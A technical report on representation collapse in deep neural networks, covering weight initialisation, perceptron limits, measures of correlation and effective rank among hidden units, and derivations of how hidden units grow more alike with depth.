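# Representation collapse with depth: how hidden units become correlated in deep networks and what this does to capacity

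## Layers, hidden units and the single perceptron

An artificial neural network computes a function by repeating one operation, which is to take a weighted sum of some numbers and pass it through a fixed curve. A deep network has many rounds of this operation, each working on the results of the one before. Representation collapse is a loss of variety in those intermediate results as the number of rounds grows. In an untrained network with random weights, the numbers inside the later rounds become nearly identical to one another, and different inputs produce almost the same numbers. People build deep networks to do more than shallow ones can, but one line of research concludes that a deep enough network is no more capable than a single perceptron, a very simple classifier from the 1950s.

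### Layers, units and training

Most of the theory treats the plainest kind of network, the fully connected one. Each round is a layer, and each layer holds a number of units. A unit takes all the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. For layer ℓ, Chang and Lin (2019), in *Vanishing Nodes*, write this as

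h(ℓ) = W(ℓ) x(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ),  x(ℓ) = φ(h(ℓ)).

Here x(ℓ−1) is the list of outputs from the layer below, W(ℓ) is a table of weights with one row per unit, b(ℓ) holds the biases and φ is the activation function. The network's input is x(0). Hidden units are the units between the input and the final output. The width N is the number of units in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Chang and Lin trained one network with 100 layers of 500 units, or 250,000 weights per layer and about 25 million in all.

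This report often refers to two activation functions. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any sum into the range from −1 to 1 and barely changes sums close to zero. The activation function must be nonlinear, because otherwise two layers in a row compute W(2)(W(1)x + b(1)) + b(2), which expands to one weight table and one bias, the same as a single layer. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, works this through for a small network and concludes that stacking layers without a nonlinear activation function is pointless.

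Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers on a set of examples are from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the derivative of the loss J with respect to each weight θ and changes the weight by −ε ∂J/∂θ, where ε is the learning rate. To first order, a step changes the loss by −ε times the sum of the squared derivatives, so the loss falls as long as ε is small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. Hanada compares the procedure to finding a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may settle in a local dip rather than the lowest point.

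The derivative for a weight in an early layer is a product, with one factor for every layer between that weight and the output. With a hundred factors, the product is about 14,000 if each factor is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if each is 0.9. Exploding gradients make training diverge, and vanishing gradients make it stall. The forward signal goes through the same kind of repeated multiplication.

### Starting weights that keep signals the right size

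Initialisation is the choice of weights before training starts. If all the weights had the same initial value, every unit in a layer would compute the same number and get the same correction at every step, so the units would stay identical throughout training. Practitioners therefore draw each weight at random from a distribution with mean zero, then choose how large the typical weight should be.

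For ReLU the calculation comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Take a unit with N incoming numbers x and independent random weights w. Its weighted sum h has variance

Var(h) = N · Var(w) · E[x²],

where E[x²] is the average square, or second moment, of the incoming numbers. Each x is the ReLU of a sum in the layer below, and that sum is negative as often as it is positive. ReLU erases the negative half, and with it half of the average square. Each further layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ · N · Var(w). Any value other than 1 compounds exponentially with depth, so He and colleagues set the factor to 1 and obtain Var(w) = 2/N. The same argument run backwards gives the same condition for the gradients when all layers have equal width. Without the ReLU, nothing halves the signal and the answer is 1/N. That is the older "Xavier" rule, and it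 suits tanh, which is almost a straight line for small sums.

The scale of the weights has a large effect on how much variance survives in a deep network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) follows random data through 20 tanh layers whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every width. At width 16, each layer passes on about 16 × 0.05² = 4% of the variance, so roughly one part in 10²⁸ remains after 20 layers. With the Xavier scale, the variance after 20 layers is 0.026 at width 16, 0.023 at width 64 and 0.027 at width 256. These values are well below 1 because tanh shrinks the signal a little at each layer. This effect weakens as the signal gets smaller, so the variance at layer ℓ falls only about as fast as 1/(2ℓ), which is 0.025 at layer 20.

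In 2015 He and colleagues also compared the two rules on ReLU networks for image recognition. At 22 layers both networks trained, but the error began to fall sooner with 2/N. At 30 layers the network with 2/N trained and the one with 1/N stalled. This is expected, because 1/N halves the variance at each layer, and thirty halvings leave about a billionth of it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a course text, still uses 2/N as the default for all networks of the ReLU family.

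All such schemes are often called norm-preserving initialisation. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) states the requirement geometrically, that multiplying a vector x by a random weight matrix W should on average preserve its squared length, E‖Wx‖² = E‖x‖². If W maps n numbers to m and the entries of x have variance 1, the left side is m·n·Var(w) and the right side is n, so Var(w) = 1/m, or 1/N when all layers have the same width N.

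Every quantity in these derivations is the average square of a single signal, so the calculation never compares two units or two inputs. Suppose a layer has two units, and on four inputs the first produces 1, 1, −1, −1. If the second produces 1, −1, 1, −1, the pair of outputs identifies each input. If the second also produces 1, 1, −1, −1, it adds no information. Each unit's average square is 1 in both cases, so norm-preserving initialisation, which fixes only the average square, controls the size of the signals but not their diversity.

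The economics text points out that with ReLU, the 2/N rule strictly preserves the second moment, not the variance, because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. It calls the difference slight, but for a normally distributed sum with variance 1, the second moment after ReLU is 0.5 and the squared mean is 1/(2π), about 0.16. Nearly a third of what the rule preserves is therefore a constant offset shared by all units in the layer.

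### What one perceptron can and cannot do

A perceptron is a single unit with a threshold in place of a smooth curve. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the points where the sum equals zero form a straight line, so the perceptron outputs 1 for points on one side of the line and 0 for the rest. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat boundary of higher dimension. Hidden layers use other curves because a threshold's derivative is zero on both sides of its jump, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

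The logical function AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Hanada's weights for it are w₁ = w₂ = 1 with a bias of −1.5. XOR, the exclusive "or", is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Perceptron output | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No choice of weights produces the XOR column. The weights and bias would have to satisfy four conditions: b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the second and third gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, credit the perceptron to Frank Rosenblatt (1958) and the impossibility result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969).

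A single perceptron can get at most three of XOR's four cases right, or 75%. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −0.5, for example, compute OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. XOR is therefore a useful test, because a network that gets all four cases right is doing something no perceptron on the same inputs can do. Chang and Lin use AND and XOR as test tasks for networks whose hidden units have become alike.

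Two layers are enough to solve XOR. One hidden unit computes OR, the other computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1 (weights −1 and −1, bias 1.5), and the output unit computes AND on those two results. The hidden layer maps both mixed inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), to the point (1,1), and one line separates that point from the other two. The construction depends on the two hidden units being different. If both computed OR, the output unit would receive only the value of OR and could again get no more than three cases right.

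### What depth should add, and what random weights do

Perceptrons can be combined to build any logic circuit, not only XOR. A network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (tanh, shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. This theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but Hanada notes that it leaves open how many hidden units are needed, which can be enormous, and whether gradient descent can find the weights.

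Deep networks can need far fewer units than shallow ones to compute the same function. Two ReLU units can make a tent, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Composing the tent with itself gives two peaks, and each further composition doubles the number, so twenty layers of two units each produce 524,288 peaks. A single hidden layer gets only one bend per ReLU unit, so it needs more than a million units to draw the same curve exactly. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, generalized this idea, proving that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units in total that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can match to an average error below 1/64.

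Telgarsky's theorem compares shallow networks with much deeper ones. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that adding a single ReLU layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs, at every fixed depth from 2 upwards. For d inputs, the deeper network in the construction needs a width of order d⁴, while the network with one layer fewer needs a width exponential in d to get the squared error below 1/24. The proof places the inputs exponentially far from the origin (or, after rescaling, makes the target function exponentially steep), so it is not evidence that everyday data requires such depth.

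These theorems concern the capacity of the architecture, meaning what some choice of weights could compute, and their proofs use carefully chosen weights. *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) describes what happens when the weights are random. One random linear layer with weight variance 1/N roughly preserves the similarities between inputs. When many such layers are stacked with a nonlinear activation function after each, all inputs of equal length converge to one point, so the whole dataset lies on a single straight line.

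Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) connected this to training in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*. They trained ReLU networks of width 128 and up to 32 layers for 75 passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Plain networks with more than about 10 layers learned essentially nothing, and the outputs of their last hidden layer had already collapsed before training. The starting weights had PyTorch's default variance rather than exactly 2/N, so signals of the wrong size may explain part of the failure.

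Representations can collapse even when signals are well scaled and layers are wide. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured the collapse in freshly initialised ReLU networks that rescale the signal before each weight matrix. By depth 128, the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions they fill, had dropped to a few percent of the width at every width from 128 to 1,024.

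Depth thus adds great power when the weights are well chosen but destroys information when they are random, and training has to begin from random weights. The word "collapse" covers two separate effects. A layer's outputs form an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. The columns can become alike, so that different units duplicate each other, or the rows can become alike, so that different inputs produce the same activations. Either can happen without the other. Two units that both output 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest are duplicates, yet they still separate the two halves. Two units whose outputs stay within 0.01 of 1 and 3, respectively, map all inputs to nearly the same point, even if their small variations are unrelated.

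Chang and Lin found that hidden units grow more alike with depth even when the gradients neither vanish nor explode, and concluded that in the limit the network degrades to a single perceptron.

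## What correlation between hidden units means and how it is measured

The similarity between two hidden units is always measured over a particular set of inputs. To compare the units in a layer, one feeds P inputs through the network and records each unit's output for each input. This gives the P × N activation matrix A, with inputs as rows and units as columns. Much of the theory for such matrices comes from neuroscience. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses stimuli as rows and neurons as columns, and applies the same formulas to recordings from mice, monkeys and humans and to a language model.

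### Comparing columns and comparing rows

A column lists one unit's outputs on all the inputs. Write mᵢ for the mean of column i, σᵢ² for its variance, and Aₚᵢ for the output of unit i on input p. The covariance of units i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = average over p of (Aₚᵢ − mᵢ)(Aₚⱼ − mⱼ),

and the unit correlation is ρᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ), which lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme, each unit is an exact linear function of the other, so the next layer gains nothing from having both. The sign doesn't matter, because a weight in the next layer can reverse it. For this reason Chang and Lin work with ρ².

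Each row lists the whole layer's response to one input. The input correlation of two inputs with rows x and x′ is the cosine of the angle between the rows, x·x′ / (‖x‖‖x′‖). *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) used a quantity of this kind to follow two inputs through a random network, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) gives the same formula. Neither source subtracts a mean.

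The name "correlation" still fits, because the two works apply the formula to the weighted sums h rather than to the outputs, and they average over random weights. Those weights have mean zero, so each sum also has mean zero over the possible draws. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) states the link between sums and outputs. If the weights have variance σ_w²/N and the biases have variance σ_b², then the sums that one unit forms for the two inputs have covariance

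Cov(h, h′) = σ_w² · (x·x′)/N + σ_b²,

where x and x′ are the rows of the layer below. Without biases, dividing by the two standard deviations leaves exactly the cosine. Input correlation is therefore a correlation over random weights for a fixed pair of inputs, and unit correlation is one over inputs for fixed weights.

Input correlation also measures the distance between two inputs' activations. If two rows have the same average square q, the average squared difference between them is 2q(1 − c), where c is their cosine. At c = 0.99 this is 0.02q, so the typical difference between the two inputs' activations is about 14% of the typical activation.

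If no means are subtracted, the N × N matrix AᵀA of inner products between columns has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the P × P matrix AAᵀ of inner products between rows. To see this, suppose AᵀAv = λv, where v and λ are nonzero. Multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av). The vector Av can't be zero, because then λv would be zero too, so λ is also an eigenvalue of AAᵀ. The same argument works in the other direction. The shared nonzero eigenvalues are the squares of A's nonzero singular values, which give the sizes of the independent directions in the table.

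The sum of the squared entries of a symmetric matrix equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so the squared inner products add up to the same total over all pairs of units as over all pairs of inputs. If all the rows lie on one line through the origin, so do all the columns. However, squaring removes the sign. Two duplicate units that output 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half give every pair of inputs a squared cosine of 1, although the two halves have opposite activations.

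### What subtracting the mean changes

A layer can have a high cosine between inputs and no correlation between units, because only the unit correlation subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs. Suppose each of 100 units outputs 1 plus a fluctuation that varies across inputs with standard deviation 0.1, and the fluctuations of different units are unrelated. The hidden vectors of two inputs then have a cosine of about 1/1.01, or 0.99, which puts them roughly 8 degrees apart. By this measure, the layer maps all inputs to nearly the same point. The correlation between any two units is still zero, because subtracting the means leaves only the unrelated fluctuations.

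The disagreement comes from the mean, not from the choice between rows and columns. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the standard way to remove such offsets from a matrix of inner products between inputs, which is to replace K = AAᵀ with HKH, where H = I − (1/P)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying A by H subtracts each column's mean, so HKH is the matrix of inner products between the rows of the centred table HA. The eigenvalue argument applies to HA as it did to A, so the centred rows and columns also agree.

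*On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which studies networks that learn from unlabelled images, calls the two failures complete collapse, in which the variances vanish, and dimensional collapse, in which the units become strongly correlated. The 100-unit layer is close to complete collapse but shows no dimensional collapse. The harm done by its shared offset depends on what follows the layer. A bias in the next layer can cancel the offset exactly, but the fluctuations that remain are a tenth of the offset's size.

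### The vanishing node indicator

A layer with 500 units has 124,750 pairs, and Chang and Lin reduce their correlations to one number, the vanishing node indicator R. It averages the squared correlations over all pairs, including each unit with itself, and weights each pair by the product of the two variances:

R = Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ² σᵢ² σⱼ² / Σᵢⱼ σᵢ² σⱼ².

Since Cᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, the numerator is the sum of all squared entries of the covariance matrix C. That sum is the trace of C², the trace being the sum of the diagonal entries. The denominator factors into (Σᵢ σᵢ²)², the squared trace of C. Therefore

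R = tr(C²) / (tr C)² = Σ λₖ² / (Σ λₖ)²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of C, the variances along its independent directions. If all the units have the same variance, the weights cancel and R is the plain mean of the N² squared correlations. R equals 1 when one direction holds all the variance and 1/N when N directions share it equally.

The reciprocal 1/R is the effective number of units. If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, 1/R is D. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for psychologists, describes such indices as replacing a set of correlated variables by an equivalent number of uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance. Neuroscientists call 1/R the participation ratio. According to earlier work that Chun and colleagues cite, the 1/R directions with the most variance typically account for 70–80% of the total variance.

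Modest correlations are enough to make 1/R small. Suppose all pairs of N units have the same correlation ρ and the variances are equal. Of the N² terms in the average, N are the units paired with themselves and equal 1, and the other N(N − 1) equal ρ². So

R = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N.

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) derived this formula in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* to interpret recordings from the taste cortex of rats. At ρ = 0.3, R is 0.0991 for 100 units and 0.0909 for 1,000 units, so 100 units count as about 10 and 1,000 units as about 11. However many units there are, the count can't exceed 1/0.3², or about 11.1. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives the general limit, which is the squared average variance divided by the average squared covariance between different units. Only the average of the squares matters, so correlations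 that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 give the same limit. If the correlation of 0.3 exists only within ten separate groups of units, the limit rises to about 111.

Chang and Lin write that R takes its minimum of 1/N when the units are independent. This holds only if the variances are equal. Consider 100 uncorrelated units, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. The variances sum to 199 and their squares sum to 10,099, so R is 10,099/199² = 0.255. The effective number of units, 1/R, is then 3.9, although no two units are correlated. R measures how unevenly a layer's variance is distributed over directions, and correlation is only one source of unevenness. Rescaling a single unit changes R, even though the next layer can undo the rescaling with its weights.

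Daneshmand and colleagues use the same ratio of traces but do not subtract the means. For the layer whose units all output 1 plus a fluctuation, their version gives 1.02 effective dimensions, while Chang and Lin's gives 100.

### Stable rank and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call rank ill-posed because an arbitrarily small change to the entries can alter it. Their example is an n × n matrix with singular values 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which has full rank n even though the first few directions dominate. Rank is especially uninformative about random networks because a square matrix of Gaussian weights is invertible with probability 1. In exact arithmetic, a linear network of constant width therefore does not lose rank at any depth.

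Software therefore counts only the singular values above some cutoff. In 2020, Daneshmand and colleagues plotted ranks counted this way for their Fashion-MNIST networks. At width 128, their cutoff was about 0.000013 times the largest singular value, so the count excluded only extremely weak directions.

Two smoother measures are common. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the centred activation matrix this equals Σλₖ/λ₁, the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction. Roy and Vetterli proposed the second measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007). It is the exponential of an entropy, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the singular value sₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values. Both measures give D for D equal singular values, and both are the same for a matrix and its transpose.

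For a layer whose variance splits into 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 along three directions, 1/R is 1/(0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 1.23 and the stable rank is 1/0.9 = 1.11. The effective rank uses the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, 0.949, 0.224 and 0.224. Their shares are 0.680, 0.160 and 0.160, which give an effective rank of 2.34. Taking square roots gives weak directions more weight. The table also includes the two layers with a uniform correlation of 0.3 and the layer with one high-variance unit.

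| Measure (on centred activations) | Variances 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 100 units, all ρ = 0.3 | 1,000 units, all ρ = 0.3 | 100 uncorrelated units, one with variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Effective number of units, 1/R | 1.23 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank | 2.34 | 94 | 959 | 88 |
| Exact rank | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The measures always come in this order, from smallest to largest, but they can differ enormously. With 1,000 units correlated at 0.3, one shared direction holds 30% of the variance and the other 999 split the rest equally. The stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share, so it would be the same if the remaining variance were spread over three directions instead of 999. The effective rank is nearly full because there are so many weak directions, and the dominant one barely affects it.

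Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, studied a trained convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters across an image. It correctly classified 90.35% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its stable rank was only about 1.05 to 1.19, while its effective rank was above 10. A stable rank near 1 is thus weak evidence of collapse, and a low effective rank is much stronger evidence because effective rank gives the highest value of the three smooth measures. *Transforming Rank* found that the effective rank of deep random networks fell to a few percent of their width.

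Removing a unit can also raise the stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba prove this with a matrix that, up to scale, is diagonal with n − 1 entries of 1 and one larger entry. In the table's last column, deleting the high-variance unit raises the stable rank from 2 to 99 and 1/R from 3.9 to 99.

If the means are not subtracted from the activation matrix, its stable rank after a random ReLU layer cannot exceed about π, however wide the layer. ReLU leaves a constant offset, which lies along one direction and accounts for about 1/π of the average squared activation. *Transforming Rank* measured stable ranks within 6% of the corresponding limit for ReLU and several other activation functions. A stable rank of 3 after one ReLU layer therefore reflects the offset, which in some residual networks grows with depth.

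The value of a measure can depend on which matrix it is applied to, so the matrix needs to be stated. For example, if the variances are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the effective rank is 2.34 for the activation matrix but 1.48 for the covariance matrix, because the covariance matrix's singular values are the variances, while the activation matrix's are proportional to their square roots.

### How many inputs the measurement needs

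All of these numbers depend on the sample of inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, and four centred rows of activations span at most three directions, so a layer of 500 units has at most three effective units on that task.

With larger samples the bias is smaller but still present. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio of a table with P inputs and Q recorded neurons satisfies, on average and under mild conditions,

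1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

One can record every unit in an artificial network, so only the inputs are a sample, and R comes out too large by roughly 1/P. A layer with 100 effective units, measured on 100 inputs, appears to have 50. This happens because the usual formula also pairs each input with itself, and those self-pairings don't average out. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by summing over distinct inputs only. They tested the correction on Llama 3, a language model whose layers output 4,096 numbers, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected count was far too low in every layer, although it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. Comparisons between layers on the same inputs are more reliable than the absolute values.

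Noise has the opposite effect, making a layer look higher-dimensional than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses the case where each row is an average over many contexts in which a word appears. Each average carries some leftover error, spread almost evenly over all directions. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so runs with the same true dimension could give different readings. A plain feedforward network always gives the same output for a given input, so its measurements don't have this problem.

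### Uncorrelated units that depend on the same number

Correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose one unit outputs z and another outputs z², where z is symmetric around zero, as a normal variable is. Their covariance is E[z³] − E[z]E[z²]. Both E[z³] and E[z] are zero by symmetry, so the units are uncorrelated. If they are rescaled to equal variance, R is ½ and they count as two units, even though z alone determines both.

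The points (z, z²) lie on a parabola. One number is enough to locate a point on it, but no straight line contains the whole curve. Chun and colleagues' dimension estimator has a local version that can distinguish these two properties by using only inputs whose activations fall within a chosen radius of some point. A short piece of a parabola is almost straight, so the local estimate approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, while the global estimate stays at 2.

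The global count is the one that matters for the next layer. A threshold unit that receives only z can split the number line at a single point. If it also receives z², it can output 1 only when z is between −1 and 1, by testing whether 1 − z² is positive. The second unit adds no information about the input, but it lets a weighted sum include another function of z. Similarly, for normal z, the outputs ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have a correlation of −0.47 and count as 1.6 effective units. Their sum is |z|, which can't be produced by rescaling either one alone.

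## Why hidden units become more alike with each layer

Two units in the same layer receive the same inputs and differ only in their weights. If the weights are random, the two weight vectors are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. At width 500, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, with either sign. The two units are therefore slightly correlated even if all the units in the layer below are uncorrelated. The next layer's inputs are already slightly correlated, so its units are more correlated still.

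A random weight matrix stretches a round cloud of points in some directions and shrinks it in others, so the cloud becomes elongated. The next matrix may undo part of this stretching, but on average the differences between directions widen with each layer. After enough layers, almost all the variance lies along one line.

### The growth of R in a linear network

This effect does not need an activation function. Suppose each layer computes x′ = Wx, where the entries of W are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N, the norm-preserving choice for a linear network. If C is the covariance matrix of one layer's units, the next layer's is C′ = WCWᵀ. Writing wᵢ for row i of W, the covariance of new units i and j is C′ᵢⱼ = wᵢᵀCwⱼ. Two standard averages over the random weights are enough for the derivation:

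E[(wᵢᵀCwⱼ)²] = tr C² / N² for two different units,

E[(wᵢᵀCwᵢ)²] = ((tr C)² + 2 tr C²) / N² for a unit paired with itself.

The numerator of R, tr C′², adds up N(N − 1) terms of the first kind and N of the second, so

E[tr C′²] = (tr C)²/N + (1 + 1/N) tr C².

The denominator is (tr C′)². The trace is a sum of N independent terms wᵢᵀCwᵢ, and each has mean tr C/N and variance 2 tr C²/N². The trace therefore has mean tr C and variance (2/N) tr C², and

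E[(tr C′)²] = (tr C)² + (2/N) tr C².

Dividing the first average by the second gives the new R in terms of the old one:

R′ = (1/N + (1 + 1/N)R) / (1 + 2R/N), or R′ − R = (1 − R)(1 + 2R) / (N + 2R).

While R is small, each layer increases it by about 1/N. The previous layer's R carries over as correlation between different units, and the pairing of each new unit with itself adds the 1/N. If the units start out uncorrelated, R is 1/N at first, about 2/N after one layer, and about 3/N after two. The effective number of units, 1/R, is therefore about N/(ℓ + 1) after ℓ layers. A single random layer of width 500 cuts 500 effective units to about 250.

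Growth stops only at R = 1, the one fixed point between 0 and 1. A linear map sends a line to a line, so a linear network can't recover from this state. Treating t = ℓ/N as a continuous variable turns the recursion into dR/dt = (1 − R)(1 + 2R), and the solution that starts near zero is

R = (e^{3t} − 1) / (e^{3t} + 2).

For N = 500 and L = 100, t is 0.2 and R is 0.215. A layer of 500 units then has fewer than five effective units, although the average signal size has not changed.

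This formula is a ratio of two averages, which differs from the average of R. Since tr C² = R(tr C)², the ratio equals a weighted average of R in which each random network has weight (tr C)². Networks with large outputs therefore get more weight, and they tend to be networks in which a single direction has stretched a lot. At N = 500 and L = 100 the distortion is small, because the trace varies between draws by only about 21% of its mean. In much deeper networks a few rare draws dominate both averages, and the formula gives a value closer to 1 than R is in a typical network.

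### Chang and Lin's formula

Chang and Lin derived a version for other weight distributions and for nonlinear activation functions. They start from the input-output Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input. By the chain rule, J is a product with one factor DW per layer, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope φ′(h) of each unit's activation function. If the inputs have mean zero and independent features with variance σₓ², and the network is close to linear over the range of inputs, then the last layer's outputs differ from their means by about Jx(0). Their covariance matrix is then about σₓ²JJᵀ, so

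R ≈ tr((JJᵀ)²) / (tr JJᵀ)² = m₂ / (N m₁²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average eigenvalue of JJᵀ and the average squared eigenvalue. Earlier work on random matrices supplies both for networks much wider than they are deep. With weight variance σ_w²/N,

m₁ = (σ_w²μ₁)^L and m₂ = (σ_w²μ₁)^{2L} · (1 + L(μ₂/μ₁² − 1 − s₁)).

The exponential factors cancel in the ratio, which leaves

R ≈ 1/N + (L/N)(μ₂/μ₁² − 1 − s₁).

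Because they cancel, R can approach 1 whether the signals grow, shrink or keep their size. The remaining symbols describe how unevenly a layer stretches its input. μ₁ is the average squared slope of the activation function over the sums that reach the units, and μ₂ is the average fourth power of the slope. So μ₂/μ₁² − 1 is the variance of the squared slopes divided by the square of their mean, and it is zero if all the slopes are equal.

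The constant s₁ is the first coefficient in the series expansion of the weight matrix's S-transform. The S-transform of a product of large independent random matrices is the product of their S-transforms. For a weight matrix whose squared singular values average 1, −s₁ is the variance of those squared values. This variance is 1 for normally distributed weights and 0 for weights that only rotate. The bracket is therefore the unevenness due to the activation function plus the unevenness due to the weights, and both add up over the layers. For a linear network with normal weights, the bracket is 1 and R ≈ (L + 1)/N, which agrees with the recursion.

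The formula relies on a linear approximation and a large-width approximation. The linear approximation uses one Jacobian for all inputs, which is reasonable when the inputs stay close together. In a ReLU network, however, distant inputs activate different sets of units and so have different Jacobians. The large-width approximation fails once L is comparable to N, and the formula then gives values above 1, although R cannot exceed 1. The table compares the formula with the ratio of averages at width 500, computed from the exact recursion for a linear network.

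| Layers | L/N | Formula, (L + 1)/N | Ratio of averages | Effective units, from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.217 | 4.6 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.002 | 0.865 | 1.2 |

In 2019 Chang and Lin checked their formula by simulation. They built networks of width 200 and 500 with 10 to 100 layers, drew fresh weights 100 times for each combination, and computed R from its definition. The inputs were 1,000 random points with variance 0.1 and, separately, 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The simulated values were very close to the formula's in both cases. Chang and Lin report similar results for linear and ReLU units and for uniformly distributed weights.

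The main test used the Hard-Tanh activation function, which leaves sums between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. If the weights preserve the variance of 0.1, a typical sum is about 0.3, and only about one in 600 falls outside the linear range. The test with random points therefore confirms the formula for a nearly linear network, and gives less evidence about strongly curved activation functions. The paper also plots the squared correlations between output units on the MNIST images. The correlations became stronger as depth increased from 5 to 50, 300 and 1,000 layers at width 200, and weaker as width increased from 5 to 50, 200 and 1,000 at a depth of 100.

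### Why one direction wins

The recursion shows that R approaches 1 but not how the individual directions separate. Lyapunov exponents describe this separation. The k-th exponent γₖ is the average growth per layer of the logarithm of the k-th largest singular value of the product of weight matrices, as depth goes to infinity.

For normal weights the exponents follow from a geometric argument. A random N × N matrix maps a vector of length 1 to one whose squared length is a sum of N squared normal numbers, divided by N. Now take two perpendicular vectors and follow the area of the rectangle they span. The new area is the length of the first image times the length of the part of the second image that is perpendicular to the first. This perpendicular part has only N − 1 free components, so it is slightly shorter on average. The strongest direction controls the growth of lengths and the strongest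 two control the growth of areas, so the second direction must grow more slowly than the first. In general

γₖ = E[½ ln(χ²/N)],

where χ² is a sum of N − k + 1 squared normal numbers.

The top two exponents differ by about 1/(2N), which is 0.001 at width 500. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the variance along the strongest direction grows about 0.2% faster per layer than the variance along the second. The ratio between them grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 500 layers and about 22,000 after 5,000. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, proved for finite networks that once L is much larger than N ln N (about 3,100 at width 500), the largest singular value exceeds the second by a factor of at least e^{cL/N} with high probability, for some constant c. When R is 0.2 after 100 layers, several strong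 directions therefore still share most of the variance. A single direction dominates only when the depth is several times the width.

The exponents also show that the ratio of averages overstates collapse at large t. The ratio falls short of 1 by about 3e^{−3t}, while the shortfall in a typical network is of order e^{−t}, the variance of the second direction relative to the first. When the depth is five times the width, the ratio of averages falls short by roughly one part in a million. The typical shortfall is a few tenths of a percent, though it varies widely between networks.

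Most of the weaker directions disappear long before that. Hanin and Paouris showed that when N and L are both large, the values of s^{2/L}, where s ranges over the singular values of the product, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The median direction then has a variance of about 0.5^L, which after 100 layers is 10⁻³⁰ to within a few powers of ten.

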